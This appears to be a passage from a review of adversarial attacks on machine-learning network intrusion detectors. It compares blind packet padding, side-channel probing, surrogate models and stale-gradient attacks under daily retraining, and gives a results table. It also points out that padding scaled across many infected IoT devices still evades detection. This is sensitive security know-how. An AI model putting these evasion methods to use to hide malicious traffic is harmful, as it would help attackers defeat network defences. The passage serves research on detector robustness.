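- **Blind changes:** A 2024 attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets. It needs no knowledge of the detector, but the padding can make traffic easier to detect.
- **Side channels:** Ennaji and colleagues infer the detector's behaviour from response times, processor load and dropped packets. These signals also vary with ordinary network conditions, and collecting them takes time.
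- **Surrogate models:** An earlier attack by Debicha and colleagues trains surrogates on traffic from infected machines. The experiment gave the attacker half of the defender's dataset, far more than an outsider could collect.

The objection to surrogate models also applies to Debicha and colleagues' later attack on ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT. The objection is stronger for ToN-IoT because that dataset contains near-identical flows, so the attacker's half of the data probably contained near-copies of flows in the defender's half.

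Retraining is another obstacle for attackers, because their knowledge of the model goes out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated attacks on an enterprise network. They retrained three detectors each day on a random sample of all the data so far, without adversarial examples. They attacked each detector using gradients that were current, one day old or two days old.

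| Detector | Attack | Accuracy before attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | FGSM | 99.7% | 75.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Plain neural network | PGD | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | FGSM | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

One round of retraining undid most of the damage. The plain network's recall was 100% before the FGSM attack and 51% under it. After a day it had recovered only to 88%, so perturbations computed from outdated gradients still hid about one attack in eight.

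The experiment has several limitations. It covers three days of one dataset with no IoT devices. The attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fall within short periods, so the training data probably changes more from day to day than a live network's would, which makes old gradients outdated sooner. The support vector machine's recovery is also surprisingly complete. A linear model retrained on overlapping data would normally keep similar weights, so an old perturbation should still do some harm.

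Daily retraining also needs fresh, correct labels, and it gives an attacker inside the network a way to influence the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this poisoning infeasible for attackers who cannot read that data, because such attackers cannot know whether their flows end up in it. Even without poisoning, an update can make a model vulnerable to inputs it previously withstood, as Angioni and colleagues found in work cited by elShehaby and Matrawy.

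Their argument is much weaker against padding and delay. They concede that retraining will probably not affect blind changes, which don't depend on a gradient. Han and colleagues' packet-level attack hid most of the Mirai scan traffic from Kitsune without feedback or knowledge of the features. It was far from blind, because it used its own model to search for changes, but it didn't need the target's gradient. Flood and colleagues' trivial edit, tested on UNSW-NB15, used no model, although it worked so well because of a flaw in the dataset.

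The effect of blind changes varies with the detector, which elShehaby and Matrawy treat as a serious limitation. It matters less to an attacker who controls many devices in separate networks. If random padding hid an infected camera in only 30% of homes, an attacker with cameras in 10,000 homes would still have 3,000 undetected cameras, without computing gradients or querying any detector.
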